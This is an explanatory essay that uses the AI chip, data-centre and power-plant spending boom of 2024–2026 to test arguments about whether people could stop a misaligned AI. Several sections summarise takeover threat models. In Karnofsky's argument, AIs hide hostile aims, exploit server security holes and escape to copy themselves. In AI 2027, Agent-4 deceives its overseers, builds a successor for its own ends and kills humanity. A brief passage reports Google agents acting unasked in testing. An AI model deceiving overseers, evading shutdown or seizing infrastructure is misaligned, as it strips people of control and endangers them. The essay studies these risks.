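# The AI infrastructure boom and the argument that people are building what a misaligned AI would need

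## The argument and the objection it answers

Since 2024, technology companies, investors and governments have put very large sums into specialised AI chips, the data centres that house them, and the power plants that supply the data centres. A smaller amount has gone into robots. Most debate about this boom concerns business, particularly whether the spending will pay for itself. But the boom also bears on a dispute among people who study the risks of advanced AI about whether anyone could stop a dangerous AI system in time.

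A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Takeover means AI systems gaining lasting control over the world's future against people's will. The physical base is the chips, data centres, power supply, robots, factories and mines an AI would need to keep running and growing. The intervention window is the period when people can see a danger building and can still stop it. Many people expect that window to stay open for a long time, mainly because of the physical base.

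The dispute concerns future systems. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also points to recent AI agents that acted autonomously and maliciously, so the finding may not hold for long.

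### Why people might keep their leverage

Software runs on machines that people currently build, fuel and repair. On his blog Cold Takes in 2022, Holden Karnofsky answered the simplest form of the objection, that AIs would be merely "virtual", so people could unplug the servers if the AIs caused trouble. Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety research, makes the similar point that an AI trying to do physical harm today mostly has to work through people, and that the most dangerous actions need several people to agree. An AI that harmed the people who maintain its hardware would undermine its own survival.

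Michael Vermeer and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, asked whether an AI that set out to kill every human being could succeed. As Vermeer reported in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), they thought that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but that a combination of engineered pathogens or a few hundred megatons of the most powerful greenhouse gases might not. They concluded that in every case the attempt would fail unless the AI met four conditions. It would have to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that do the killing, persuade people to help it while hiding its actions for long enough, and carry on without human support after society began to collapse.

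A chip factory or power station takes years to plan and build. It needs land, permits, suppliers and a large workforce, so it is hard to hide. Before an AI could do without people, it would have to make sure that robots could run the power stations, repair the data centres and make new chips, and people would be able to see that work under way. Meanwhile, the AI would still depend on people who could cut the power, withhold spare parts or stop working. People could therefore still intervene until late in the process, perhaps until the last few human jobs in the chain had gone.

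One attraction of this view is that it requires very little understanding of AI. Counting power stations is much easier than checking what goals a trained system has ended up with, which researchers have no reliable way to do.

### What an AI would need to do without people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR (an organisation that measures what AI systems can do), proposed a self-sufficient AI population as a less vague milestone than "artificial general intelligence". The milestone, which she described in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, also provides a standard for assessing the objection. She defines it as a set of AI systems and the infrastructure that enables them, such that if every human suddenly died "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely". The infrastructure covers chips, the industry that makes and powers them, and robots able to build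 and maintain that industry.

Just to avoid powering down, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace everything that keeps them running. With present hardware, that means directing swarms of robots around power plants and data centres. Making more copies of themselves would be even harder. For a while, they could run more copies on the same chips by making their own code more efficient. After that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips with lithography machines, and construct new buildings and power sources. Cotra says that today's systems cannot do this.

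Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI that could in principle run every step of its own production would not count if people still did the physical work of building and maintaining power plants. If those people died, the AI might struggle to build the robots it needed before the grid failed. Cotra sees the deployment requirement as a merit. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment suppliers to race to automate as soon as AI can do the work, because automation would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years.

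Self-sufficiency matters for extinction because AIs that killed everyone before achieving it would also destroy themselves. Takeover is a broader category than extinction, and Cotra adds two qualifications about it. AIs might become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into providing the infrastructure, perhaps in secret. They might also take over, and keep robust control, while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

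The second qualification weakens the objection more. Dependence gives people leverage only if they are free to use it, and plenty of rulers have depended on workers who had no say. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer, argues that once people have lost control they will probably not get it back, so an AI would be in no hurry and could order some of the population to do whatever it still needed done. Coefficient Giving credits Cotra with the stronger claim that any durable takeover requires self-sufficiency, but she claims less than that in Planned Obsolescence. An AI also would not need the whole industrial chain on the first day. With a stock of working chips and enough fuel, it could go without a chip factory for some time, provided it was confident of getting one later.

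The objection holds only in a weaker form. An AI needs to be self-sufficient, or at least have a safe route to self-sufficiency, to kill everyone. Lasting control requires a physical base, but humans could do some of the work there.

It is also hard to tell when the window is closing. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, many robots are at work, and people still do occasional tasks, but nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. This uncertainty makes it hard for people to know how much leverage they have left and to use it in time.

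### The reply in five premises

People who reject the objection can agree that a takeover needs hardware and that everyone will see the hardware going up. They deny that anyone will be alarmed enough to stop it, because companies and governments will be building it for their own reasons. Karnofsky stated the core of this argument in Cold Takes. He expected that, by default, people would do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, simply because it is profitable. He estimated that the computing power used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, and their owner would have a strong incentive to put them to work. He thought misaligned AIs in that position would mostly behave themselves while their numbers and economic role grew. He compared them to a population on the brink of revolt, which avoids isolated,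 doomed attacks until it sees a real chance of winning.

Written out, the reply has five premises.

1. A lasting takeover needs a physical base.
2. Companies and states will pay for that base for ordinary reasons, such as profit and military competition.
3. Their spending will reach every necessary part of the base, including the parts that replace human labour.
4. A misaligned AI could come to control it.
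5. Until then, the AI need show no hostile intent.

If all five premises hold, the years of construction give people no useful warning. The objectors accept the first premise, and the disagreement is about the other four.

The second premise can hold without the third. A company that builds a data centre has paid for a piece of the physical base, but it may go on employing electricians there for as long as they cost less than robots. The third premise requires the money to reach every link in the chain, including the dull or unprofitable ones. If nobody automates one step in making chips, an AI still needs the people who do that step. Given Cotra's second qualification, such a gap would not refute the reply outright, since those people might be working under the AI's control. But it would give them some of the bargaining power that the objectors say people will have.

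The obvious objection to the fourth premise, about control, is that people will own all this equipment and control access to it. Karnofsky wrote that if it became clear to everyone that AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. So the AIs would need property safe from shutdown. They might recruit or threaten people into renting it for them. They might exploit security holes in a company's servers, so that the machines appeared to be doing the company's work while doing something else. Or they might already be operating enough military equipment to defend a site. All this is speculative, as he acknowledged. He also doubted that deploying AIs cautiously would remove the danger, because if people created only a few, one that escaped could copy itself with little competition for server space.

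The reply allows for some visible signs of hostile intent. Karnofsky expected scattered incidents and some warning signs, but thought that none of them would make the world give up AI. The fifth premise therefore assumes that an AI will be patient and skilled enough to hide its aims, and that people who glimpse those aims will carry on anyway.

### How AI 2027 tells the story

The best-known full version of the argument is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and has two alternative endings. In the "race" ending, a misaligned AI takes control from humans.

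In the AI 2027 scenario, a company called OpenBrain has a misaligned system, Agent-4, by September 2027. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape its data centre, because the company will give it more responsibility and let it design its successor as long as it seems trustworthy. The safety team finds signs of trouble, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. With a Chinese rival two months behind, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the system. Agent-4 then builds Agent-5 to serve its own ends. The scenario's summary says the AI uses the race with China as an excuse to get itself deployed ever more widely, which is not difficult because "it's what the humans wanted to do anyways".

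In 2028, America and China each set up special economic zones, where the AI acts as central planner and governments waive the usual red tape. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. Workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere come for very high pay, and the AI uses smartphones and augmented-reality glasses to instruct them in every detail of building factories. Some of the new capacity makes consumer goods or weapons, but most of it goes into making more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million new robots a month. On its own, this robot economy would double in about a year, and trade with the ordinary economy makes it grow faster. New zones spread around the world in late 2029. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander explained that a misaligned AI could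 move against people as early as 2030 because by then it would have automated enough of the economy to survive without them, which is Cotra's condition for extinction.

AI 2027 gives December 2027 as probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their future, but the special economic zones do not exist until 2028. People therefore lose control while the AI still needs them for construction work. The race ending illustrates Cotra's second qualification as much as it illustrates a robot economy removing people's chance of control.

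The AIs in the story also help create the "ordinary reasons" for building. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Kokotajlo evidently thinks people would have strong reasons to build anyway. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described enormous pressure to build a robot economy run by superintelligent AI, since whoever did so first would gain unheard-of economic and military advantages.

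None of this is evidence that events will go this way. Kokotajlo and his co-authors call AI 2027 one of many possible futures. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but they warn that their forecast is much less grounded after 2026, and that AI ability could plausibly advance up to about five times slower or faster than they describe for 2027. In a later note they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The scenario shows that the premises can fit together into a detailed story, but not that each one is true, and sympathetic readers have disputed some of the details. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a review from April 2025, questions the emphasis on humanoid robots, because billions of people can already follow instructions and other body plans would probably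 suit an automated economy better.

### What the boom can be evidence for

In the other ending of AI 2027, "slowdown", OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and eventually builds a superintelligence that does serve its American overseers, but the special economic zones are still built. America makes about a million cars a month, so AI 2027 estimates that converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. It projects a million a month (counting autonomous vehicles and assembly-line machines) by the middle of 2028, earlier than in the race ending. An observer who could see only the factories could not tell which ending was happening.

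The same holds for the real boom, and a line of probability theory makes the point exact. On seeing the boom, the odds that some AI is misaligned should change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(boom if misaligned) / P(boom if not misaligned)

A company that expects customers will order chips whether or not the model running on them has hidden goals. The two probabilities are then nearly equal, the fraction is close to one, and the odds stay where they were. Heavy investment is therefore evidence neither for nor against the presence of a misaligned AI. The fraction would move away from one only if AI systems were steering investment decisions, and checking for that would mean examining how companies make those decisions rather than how much they build.

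This limits one of Cotra's own suggestions. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that a near-term model trying to take over would be taking steps towards greater self-sufficiency, and that people could watch for signs of that. This would work only for steps that no company would take for its own reasons. An AI that secretly rented servers would stand out, but if a data centre's owner replaced the technicians with robots, it would look like a cost saving.

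The boom can test the second and third premises. Sustained spending by companies that expect to profit from it is direct evidence that people will pay for a physical base for ordinary reasons. Testing the third premise requires checking whether the data centres are running or only announced, whether robots can do the work that technicians do now, and who makes the chips and spare parts. If money kept flowing into buildings and power while people still did the repairs, that would support the second premise but weaken the third. Observers can read the same facts very differently. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra expects self-sufficient AI fairly soon, while Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, suspects that it may never come.

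The second premise is also about the future, so past spending supports it only to the extent that the reasons for that spending are likely to last. Companies that invest because customers are already paying for AI will probably continue, but those that invest because their rivals are investing could stop after one bad year.

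## Why companies are spending so much

The largest investors in the boom are the hyperscalers, companies that run computing on a massive scale, chiefly Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Their accounts and their executives' statements to investors are the best available test of the second premise, that companies will have ordinary reasons to pay for the physical base. These sources also help to separate two of those reasons, demand from paying customers and fear of rivals.

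### What the four companies spend

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment.

| Capex, $ billion | 2025 | July–September 2026 | Expected for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | about 91 | 51.4 | 195–205 (company guidance) |
| Amazon | 128 | about 76 | about 220 (company guidance) |
| Microsoft | – | 45.2 | about 175 (press figure) |
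| Meta | – | – | about 150 (press figure) |

*Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) gives Alphabet's spending from its quarterly results, along with growth rates from which the 2025 total can be calculated. Amazon's annual totals come from *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026), and Microsoft's quarterly figures come from the Israeli news site ynet. The full-year figures for Microsoft and Meta are weaker evidence because they come from LaC News24 (2026), an Italian regional news site, rather than the companies. Still, the four companies' spending adds up to roughly $745 billion, which is consistent with the "well over $700 billion" in CNA's *Alphabet stock sinks as search woes cause revenue miss, cash burn worsens*.

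The companies don't all count spending in the same way. Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so its first fiscal quarter is the third calendar quarter. LaC News24 lists Microsoft's $175 billion under 2026 without distinguishing fiscal from calendar years. Press reports also give a figure of more than $77 billion for Amazon's quarter, probably because some reporters use the gross figure and others subtract what Amazon received from property sales and incentives.

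Alphabet's quarterly spending rose from about $13 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $24 billion a year later and $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company spent $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it would need to spend another $63 billion in the last three to reach the low end of its guidance for the year.

Both Alphabet and Amazon expect to spend more in 2027, but neither has said how much. According to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, told investors that capex would "increase significantly" and promised details with the next results. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reported that Alphabet's capex was expected to reach $300 billion in 2027, but that figure isn't company guidance. Bank of America forecast that the hyperscalers together could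 spend $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24.

### Customers, revenue and rivals

The cycle starts with customers who want more computing than the companies have. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast as Amazon added it. Jassy has an incentive to describe demand as strong, so Alphabet's behaviour is better evidence. In July, S&P Global (2026) reported that Alphabet was renting extra capacity from other cloud companies because it was short of its own, and that the higher cost would hurt its profit margins.

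Customers have also signed long contracts. A cloud company's backlog is the value of services that customers have agreed to buy but not yet received. CNA put Google Cloud's backlog at $561 billion, and Alphabet expects more than 55% of it to become revenue within two years. Amazon's backlog is $578 billion, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, an account of Amazon's October investor call for a Chinese financial news site.

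New capacity brings in revenue quickly. Amazon (2026) reported that quarterly sales at its cloud business, AWS, rose 39% in a year to $46.0 billion, while operating profit rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48%. Part of Google's growth comes from selling its own AI chips, called TPUs, to other companies, rather than from computing in its data centres. The companies also charge for access to AI models. On Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several developers, the amount of text and other data processed grew nearly seventeenfold in a year.

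The companies spend that money on more capacity, and they now also raise money from outside. Amazon's operations generated $168 billion in the twelve months to September, but it spent about $211 billion on property and equipment. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, including $10 billion to Berkshire Hathaway. In the third quarter it borrowed $28.7 billion through bonds and sold another $12.4 billion of new shares. LaC News24 counted $218 billion of bonds issued by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the first nine months of 2026.

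Fear of rivals influences how far ahead of demand executives decide to build. According to 鲍, Jassy called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said that Amazon had to invest if it wanted to stay in the lead. He explained that a lead is so valuable because companies that move their data and software to AWS tend to run their AI there too, which then increases their use of AWS's ordinary computing and storage. A customer that Amazon turns away for lack of chips may therefore be lost for many years.

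Overbuilding costs much less than underbuilding, as long as demand keeps growing. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% a year in 2027 and 2028. If he is right, a company that built 40% too much capacity would fill the surplus in about a year. So it is rational to err on the side of building too much, even for an executive who expects to waste some of the money. But if demand levelled off, the same surplus could sit idle until the chips were obsolete, and companies that had built less would be better off.

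It's hard to say how much of the spending is due to rivalry, since Jassy's argument for keeping the lead is also about future customers. CNA reported that investors worried both about overspending and about companies falling behind by spending too little.

Some of the demand for computing may depend on the cloud companies' own investments. Asianet Newsable, in *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations* (2026), attributed much of AWS's momentum to OpenAI and Anthropic, two AI developers that buy huge amounts of computing. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, and its profits a year earlier included a $9.5 billion gain on that stake. Rijo reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026) that Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority share. When a cloud company invests in its own customer, some of the customer's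 spending is the cloud company's money coming back. The computing is still being used, but this demand could shrink quickly if investors stopped funding AI developers.

Circular funding may make the spending less durable, but the companies are still building because they expect to sell computing at a profit.

### What governments add

American states encourage the boom with tax breaks for data centres, and the federal government has made some of its land available for them. Direct help seems small next to the companies' own spending, at least at Amazon. If property sales and incentives explain the gap between the two figures for its third-quarter capex, they covered only about 2% of the total. That comparison understates the value of tax breaks, because a tax that a company never pays does not show up as an incentive. Governments also take money from the companies. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion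 European fine in the third quarter over its Android phone software.

Rivalry with China gives governments a reason to want data centres even when they aren't paying for them. American export rules bar companies from selling the most advanced chips directly to Chinese firms. But the rules let those firms use the chips remotely, so Chinese customers can help pay for data centres in other countries. LaC News24 cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has asked data-centre customers to reserve at least 51% of their services for clients outside China. The request would apply only to future contracts and would still leave up to 49% for clients in China.

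States are customers too. NATO was among the organisations that signed new agreements with AWS in the months before October. Commercial demand is enough to explain the spending so far, so none of this shows that military competition is driving it. Competition between states would matter more if commercial demand failed, because a government that saw computing as a military asset might keep paying for it at a loss.

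### Why the money goes to computing

According to S&P Global, about 60% of Alphabet's planned spending for 2026 is for servers, the machines that hold the chips. The other 40% is for data centres and networking equipment. On a budget of about $200 billion, that is roughly $120 billion for servers and $80 billion for the rest.

Capex leaves out some of what the companies are paying for. Alphabet put $11 billion into inventory in the first nine months of 2026, apparently in large part to build TPU systems for sale, and this is not counted as capex. It has also signed $130.5 billion of leases for data centres and energy that have not yet begun. Rijo found another $98.5 billion of guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, under which Alphabet has to pay if a tenant fails to. Leases and guarantees like these let a hyperscaler get a power plant or a building built without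 buying it.

Spending figures also overstate the growth in physical capacity when prices rise. In July, Amazon raised its 2026 spending plan from $200 billion to $220 billion, an increase Asianet Newsable linked to a shortage of memory chips. Some of the extra $20 billion may be buying the same machines at a higher price.

Companies are spending much less on robots. Amazon's $220 billion includes robots, satellites and the company's own chips, but most of it is for AWS. Profit margins help to explain why. AWS kept about 39 cents of each dollar of sales as operating profit in the third quarter, while Amazon's North American retail business, which uses warehouse robots, kept about 8 cents. Margins are not the same as returns on investment, and a robot that replaces expensive labour can be a very good purchase. But AWS has customers waiting for its next data centre, while a warehouse robot mostly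 saves money in a business where online sales grew by only 2%.

Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which includes the self-driving taxi company Waymo, had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter, about 1% of Google Cloud's. Waymo now operates in 15 American cities, so there is a market for machines that act in the physical world, but it is tiny compared with the market for computing.

This is a problem for the third premise, which requires the spending to reach every necessary part of the physical base. Companies seeking profit invest where customers are already paying, and so far customers are paying mostly for computing. The reply to the objection could still be right if AI later makes robots profitable, because companies would then have the same ordinary reasons to build robots as they now have to build data centres. But that is a prediction, and today's spending on chips does not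 confirm it.

### Whether the companies can keep paying

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital expenditure. A company with negative free cash flow has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep investing.

Alphabet's free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was minus $9,065 million. According to the company's release, its operations generated $42,290 million and it spent $51,355 million on property and equipment. ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026) gives the same negative figure, while ynet printed the amount without its minus sign. Alphabet's free cash flow had also been negative the quarter before, for the first time in its 22 years as a public company.

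Alphabet's free cash flow was negative in the quarter partly because of the European fine and the build-up of TPU inventory, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Without the fine and the $3.2 billion that went into inventory, it would have been close to zero. But Alphabet plans capex of at least $63 billion for the next quarter, so a much larger shortfall is likely even if nothing unusual happens. Analysts expect free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter that ends in September 2027.

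Amazon's free cash flow fell to minus $42.4 billion over twelve months, from $14.8 billion a year earlier. Microsoft's fell 27% but was still positive, at $18.6 billion for the quarter.

Judging by these numbers, the boom's growth is at greater risk than its present size. Cash from Amazon's operations covered about 80% of its capital spending over the year, and Alphabet's covered about 82% in the third quarter. Without new money from lenders or shareholders, each company could still pay for about four-fifths of what it is building now. Alphabet also had $265 billion in cash and securities at the end of September. If its operations kept generating $42 billion a quarter, that reserve could cover the rest of its spending at the planned fourth-quarter rate for two to three years.

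But neither company can keep increasing its spending at the recent rate. Amazon's purchases of property and equipment rose by 82% in a year, while the cash from its operations rose by 29%. When investment grows that much faster than income, outsiders have to fund a larger share of it every year. Bank of America forecasts that the hyperscalers will spend about $163 billion more than their operations bring in during 2027, and Goldman Sachs, also according to LaC News24, expects them to borrow another $400 billion that year.

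Current profits may also make the investment look better than it is. Accountants spread the cost of a server over the years it is in use and call each year's share depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, about a sixth of its capital spending, so most of the cost of the new equipment has yet to reduce its profits. Google Cloud looks very profitable now, but it will have to earn a lot more to stay that way as depreciation rises.

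AI may also damage the business that pays for it. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Alphabet's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, attributed the unexpectedly sharp slowdown to people's use of AI Mode, a chatbot version of the search engine in which Google is still experimenting with advertisements. The problem may pass if Google learns to sell advertising there, but otherwise Alphabet will be losing income from its main business just as it needs more money for data centres.

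Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in after-hours trading following its results on 28 October, wiping out over $280 billion of market value. They fell more than 12% in the next full session. Amazon's shares fell 7% after hours a day later. The analyst Luke Lango argued that demand was not lacking and that investors were punishing Alphabet for how it paid for the build-out. Microsoft's results fit that explanation. Its cloud business grew quickly, and it spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, less than the $50.7 billion analysts had expected. Its shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading, although LaC News24 later described them as little changed.

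If investors keep rewarding restraint, executives will have more reason to fear overbuilding. They hadn't changed course by the end of October. Even after Alphabet's shares dropped, Amazon told investors that its capital spending would rise significantly in 2027.

Contracts will also keep some of the spending going. Rijo found that Alphabet has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, covering chips, servers and electricity but also things unrelated to AI, such as video rights. A company that has promised to buy equipment for years cannot simply stop after one bad quarter. Such promises would also make a real downturn worse. Alphabet would have to pay out on its guarantees for other companies' data centres when tenants ran out of money, probably at the same time as its own cloud customers were cutting back.

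In the same filing, Alphabet warned investors that AI agents built by Google had sometimes done things in testing that nobody had asked them to do. The company listed this behaviour among its business risks while committing to years of further purchases, which fits Karnofsky's expectation that people would see warning signs and keep building. The behaviour is not evidence that the agents had hidden goals.

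### What a crash would leave behind

Critics can argue that the boom will end before it produces anything a misaligned AI could use. A crash might begin when AI developers can't raise enough money to pay for the computing they have ordered. Cloud companies would lose some of those orders and cut their own, and suppliers of chips and power equipment would then cancel expansions. People would have more time to intervene and to learn how to check what goals an AI system has.

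Investors can lose their money while the things they paid for survive. Railway shares ruined many British investors in the late 1840s, but trains kept using the lines. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could sell. After many of them went bankrupt, other companies bought the cable cheaply and later filled it with internet traffic.

Part of the spending on AI buys things that can stay useful for decades, such as data-centre buildings, their cooling systems and their grid connections. Chips wear out, and newer ones do more work for the same electricity, so an unused chip loses most of its value within a few years. People could still use a bankrupt railway company's track 20 years later, but few of a bankrupt cloud company's chips would be worth running after that long. On Alphabet's figures, about 60% of the money goes into servers.

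How much a crash would matter depends on when an AI might try to take over. If it tried within two or three years of the crash, most of the chips would still work and would probably be cheap. Companies with large cash reserves, such as Alphabet, could buy them from failed competitors, which would put more computing under fewer owners. If it tried fifteen years after the crash, it would need new chips, so chip factories would need to have stayed in business.

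A crash would probably do the most damage to the parts of the physical base that have hardly been started. The hyperscalers could keep running their current data centres on revenue from existing customers. Companies that sell robots have much less revenue and would find it harder to raise money once investors had lost heavily on AI.

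## Data-centre campuses: what has been built

Most of the hyperscalers' money ends up in data-centre campuses, groups of large buildings filled with AI chips. The biggest can now draw about a gigawatt of electricity, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks 99 AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements, and puts their combined computing capacity at 15.7 gigawatts. Of the physical base a misaligned AI would need, these campuses are the part that ordinary investment seems most likely to supply.

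### What a campus contains

A campus exists to run accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic inside AI models. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin uses an Nvidia system in which fast switches connect the 72 accelerators in each rack. Optical fibre links the racks, so thousands of chips can work on one task. heise online's *Microsoft unveils the "world's most powerful data center"* gives Microsoft's own inventory of the site, which includes 26.5 million pounds of structural steel, 120 miles of underground power cable and 72.6 miles of pipe.

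Much of that pipe is for cooling, since nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how a closed-loop system works. Pumps push a coolant, usually water mixed with an antifreeze, through the racks. The warm liquid flows outside, where fans blow air over the pipes, and then returns to the chips. At Fairwater the cooling equipment takes up almost as much space as the computers.

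A campus also needs a substation to take power from the grid and, usually, rows of diesel generators in case the main supply fails. Some sites have their own gas-fired power plants.

Companies describe the size of a campus in two different ways, which makes their announcements hard to compare. IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. Total facility power also covers cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates the two as follows:

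total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of a campus's total power capacity to its IT power capacity, which is the power available for its computers. Epoch assumes a ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others. At 1.4, a one-gigawatt campus may have about 700 megawatts for its computers. Epoch estimates that a campus costs $38 billion to build per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking.

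### From cleared land to running chips

GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch AI's data take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. The first building at OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, was near the fast end of that range. Land clearing began at the end of May 2024, according to Epoch's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. About a year later, the cooling machines were in place and Oracle, which owns the chips, began delivering racks. Epoch thinks the building was fully running by late September 2025, 16 months after clearing began.

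A building can look finished from above but do no computing for months while crews install the racks, connect the coolant and test everything. At Abilene, Epoch mistook finished-looking buildings for working ones. It estimated that the campus was running at 0.6 gigawatts, then halved the figure in April 2026 after a post by Oracle implied that only two buildings were working.

Heat is a better sign that a data centre is operating. On 31 August 2026, a drone company filmed six tents in infrared at Prometheus, a Meta site in Ohio where some of the chips are in weatherproof tents. The roof vents were bright on four of them, and about 69% of the turbine capacity at the neighbouring gas plant appeared to be running. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* counts those four tents as operating, but not the other two.

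Few sites get that kind of check. Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so a site listed at 1,000 megawatts could easily have 750 or 1,350. Its database also covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity.

### Stargate

On 21 January 2025 at the White House, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. The partners would spend $500 billion over four years on 10 gigawatts of AI computing in the United States, according to IntuitionLabs' *Stargate Project* (2025).

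The $500 billion was a target, and the partners have made much smaller commitments that outsiders can check. *IA américaine*, an article on the French technology news site LeMagIT, argued that apart from SoftBank's promise to contribute when needed, the early investment had mostly amounted to two Oracle data centres at Abilene that Oracle had planned to occupy anyway. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI in December 2025, but that bought about 11% of the company and was not tied to any one site.

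Installed equipment is a firmer measure than promised spending. Epoch AI puts the cost of the whole Abilene campus at $31.2 billion, about 6% of the promised sum. In April 2026, Epoch's *OpenAI Stargate* found active development at seven American sites, with more than 9 gigawatts of total facility power planned. At the $30 billion per gigawatt that Epoch considers typical, completing all seven would cost roughly $280 billion.

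Abilene has eight buildings of about 103 megawatts of IT power each. On 10 September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of them, or 618 megawatts, to OpenAI. It gave no date for the other two. Epoch estimates that they started up around the beginning of November, based on the assumption that they would progress as quickly as an earlier building. They would bring the campus to 824 megawatts.

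All the Stargate capacity that Epoch AI lists as operating is in Abilene, where land clearing began almost eight months before the White House announcement. In April, workers were putting up steel and roofs at two other Texas sites, in Shackelford and Milam counties, and laying foundations in New Mexico, Wisconsin and Michigan. The seventh site, in Lordstown, Ohio, is mainly a factory for servers and data-centre equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate Milam* showed no power online in July, and *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, also from Epoch AI, listed that campus as still under construction in September.

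Construction has fallen behind schedule, though not severely. In March 2026 Oracle planned to finish all eight Abilene buildings by mid-2026. OpenAI had said Milam and Lordstown could reach a combined 1.5 gigawatts by 2027, but Epoch now expects Milam to be complete in late 2028 and has no date for Lordstown.

The best-known cancellation was an extension at Abilene that would have brought the site to about 2 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reported that financing talks had failed and that power for the extension was about a year away. By then Nvidia would be selling a better generation of chips, so OpenAI would have been paying for outdated hardware. Oracle called the coverage false but did not say in its statement whether the extension had been dropped. A separate 4.5-gigawatt agreement between Oracle and OpenAI remained in place.

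Microsoft then partnered with the developer, Crusoe, to build 900 megawatts of capacity next door. A cancelled project reduces the amount of AI infrastructure only if nobody else takes it over, and the same is true of a bankrupt company's chips.

### OpenAI's commitments to 2030 and beyond

In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a much bigger campus, on the grounds of a former uranium plant in Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own and operate it. The plan includes at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure. The first 800 megawatts of computing are due in 2028, and construction is planned to continue through 2032. OpenAI has not said what the campus will cost, but Deutscher cites a Wall Street Journal report that it will hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

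Nvidia is helping to guarantee the deal by backing the first 4.25 gigawatts. It has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else wants the site. If SB Energy had to sell, Nvidia would make up a shortfall of as much as $105 billion. Nvidia is in effect insuring one of its own customers, which adds to the circular funding among the cloud companies. The guarantee also makes it more likely that somebody will finish the campus even if OpenAI runs short of money.

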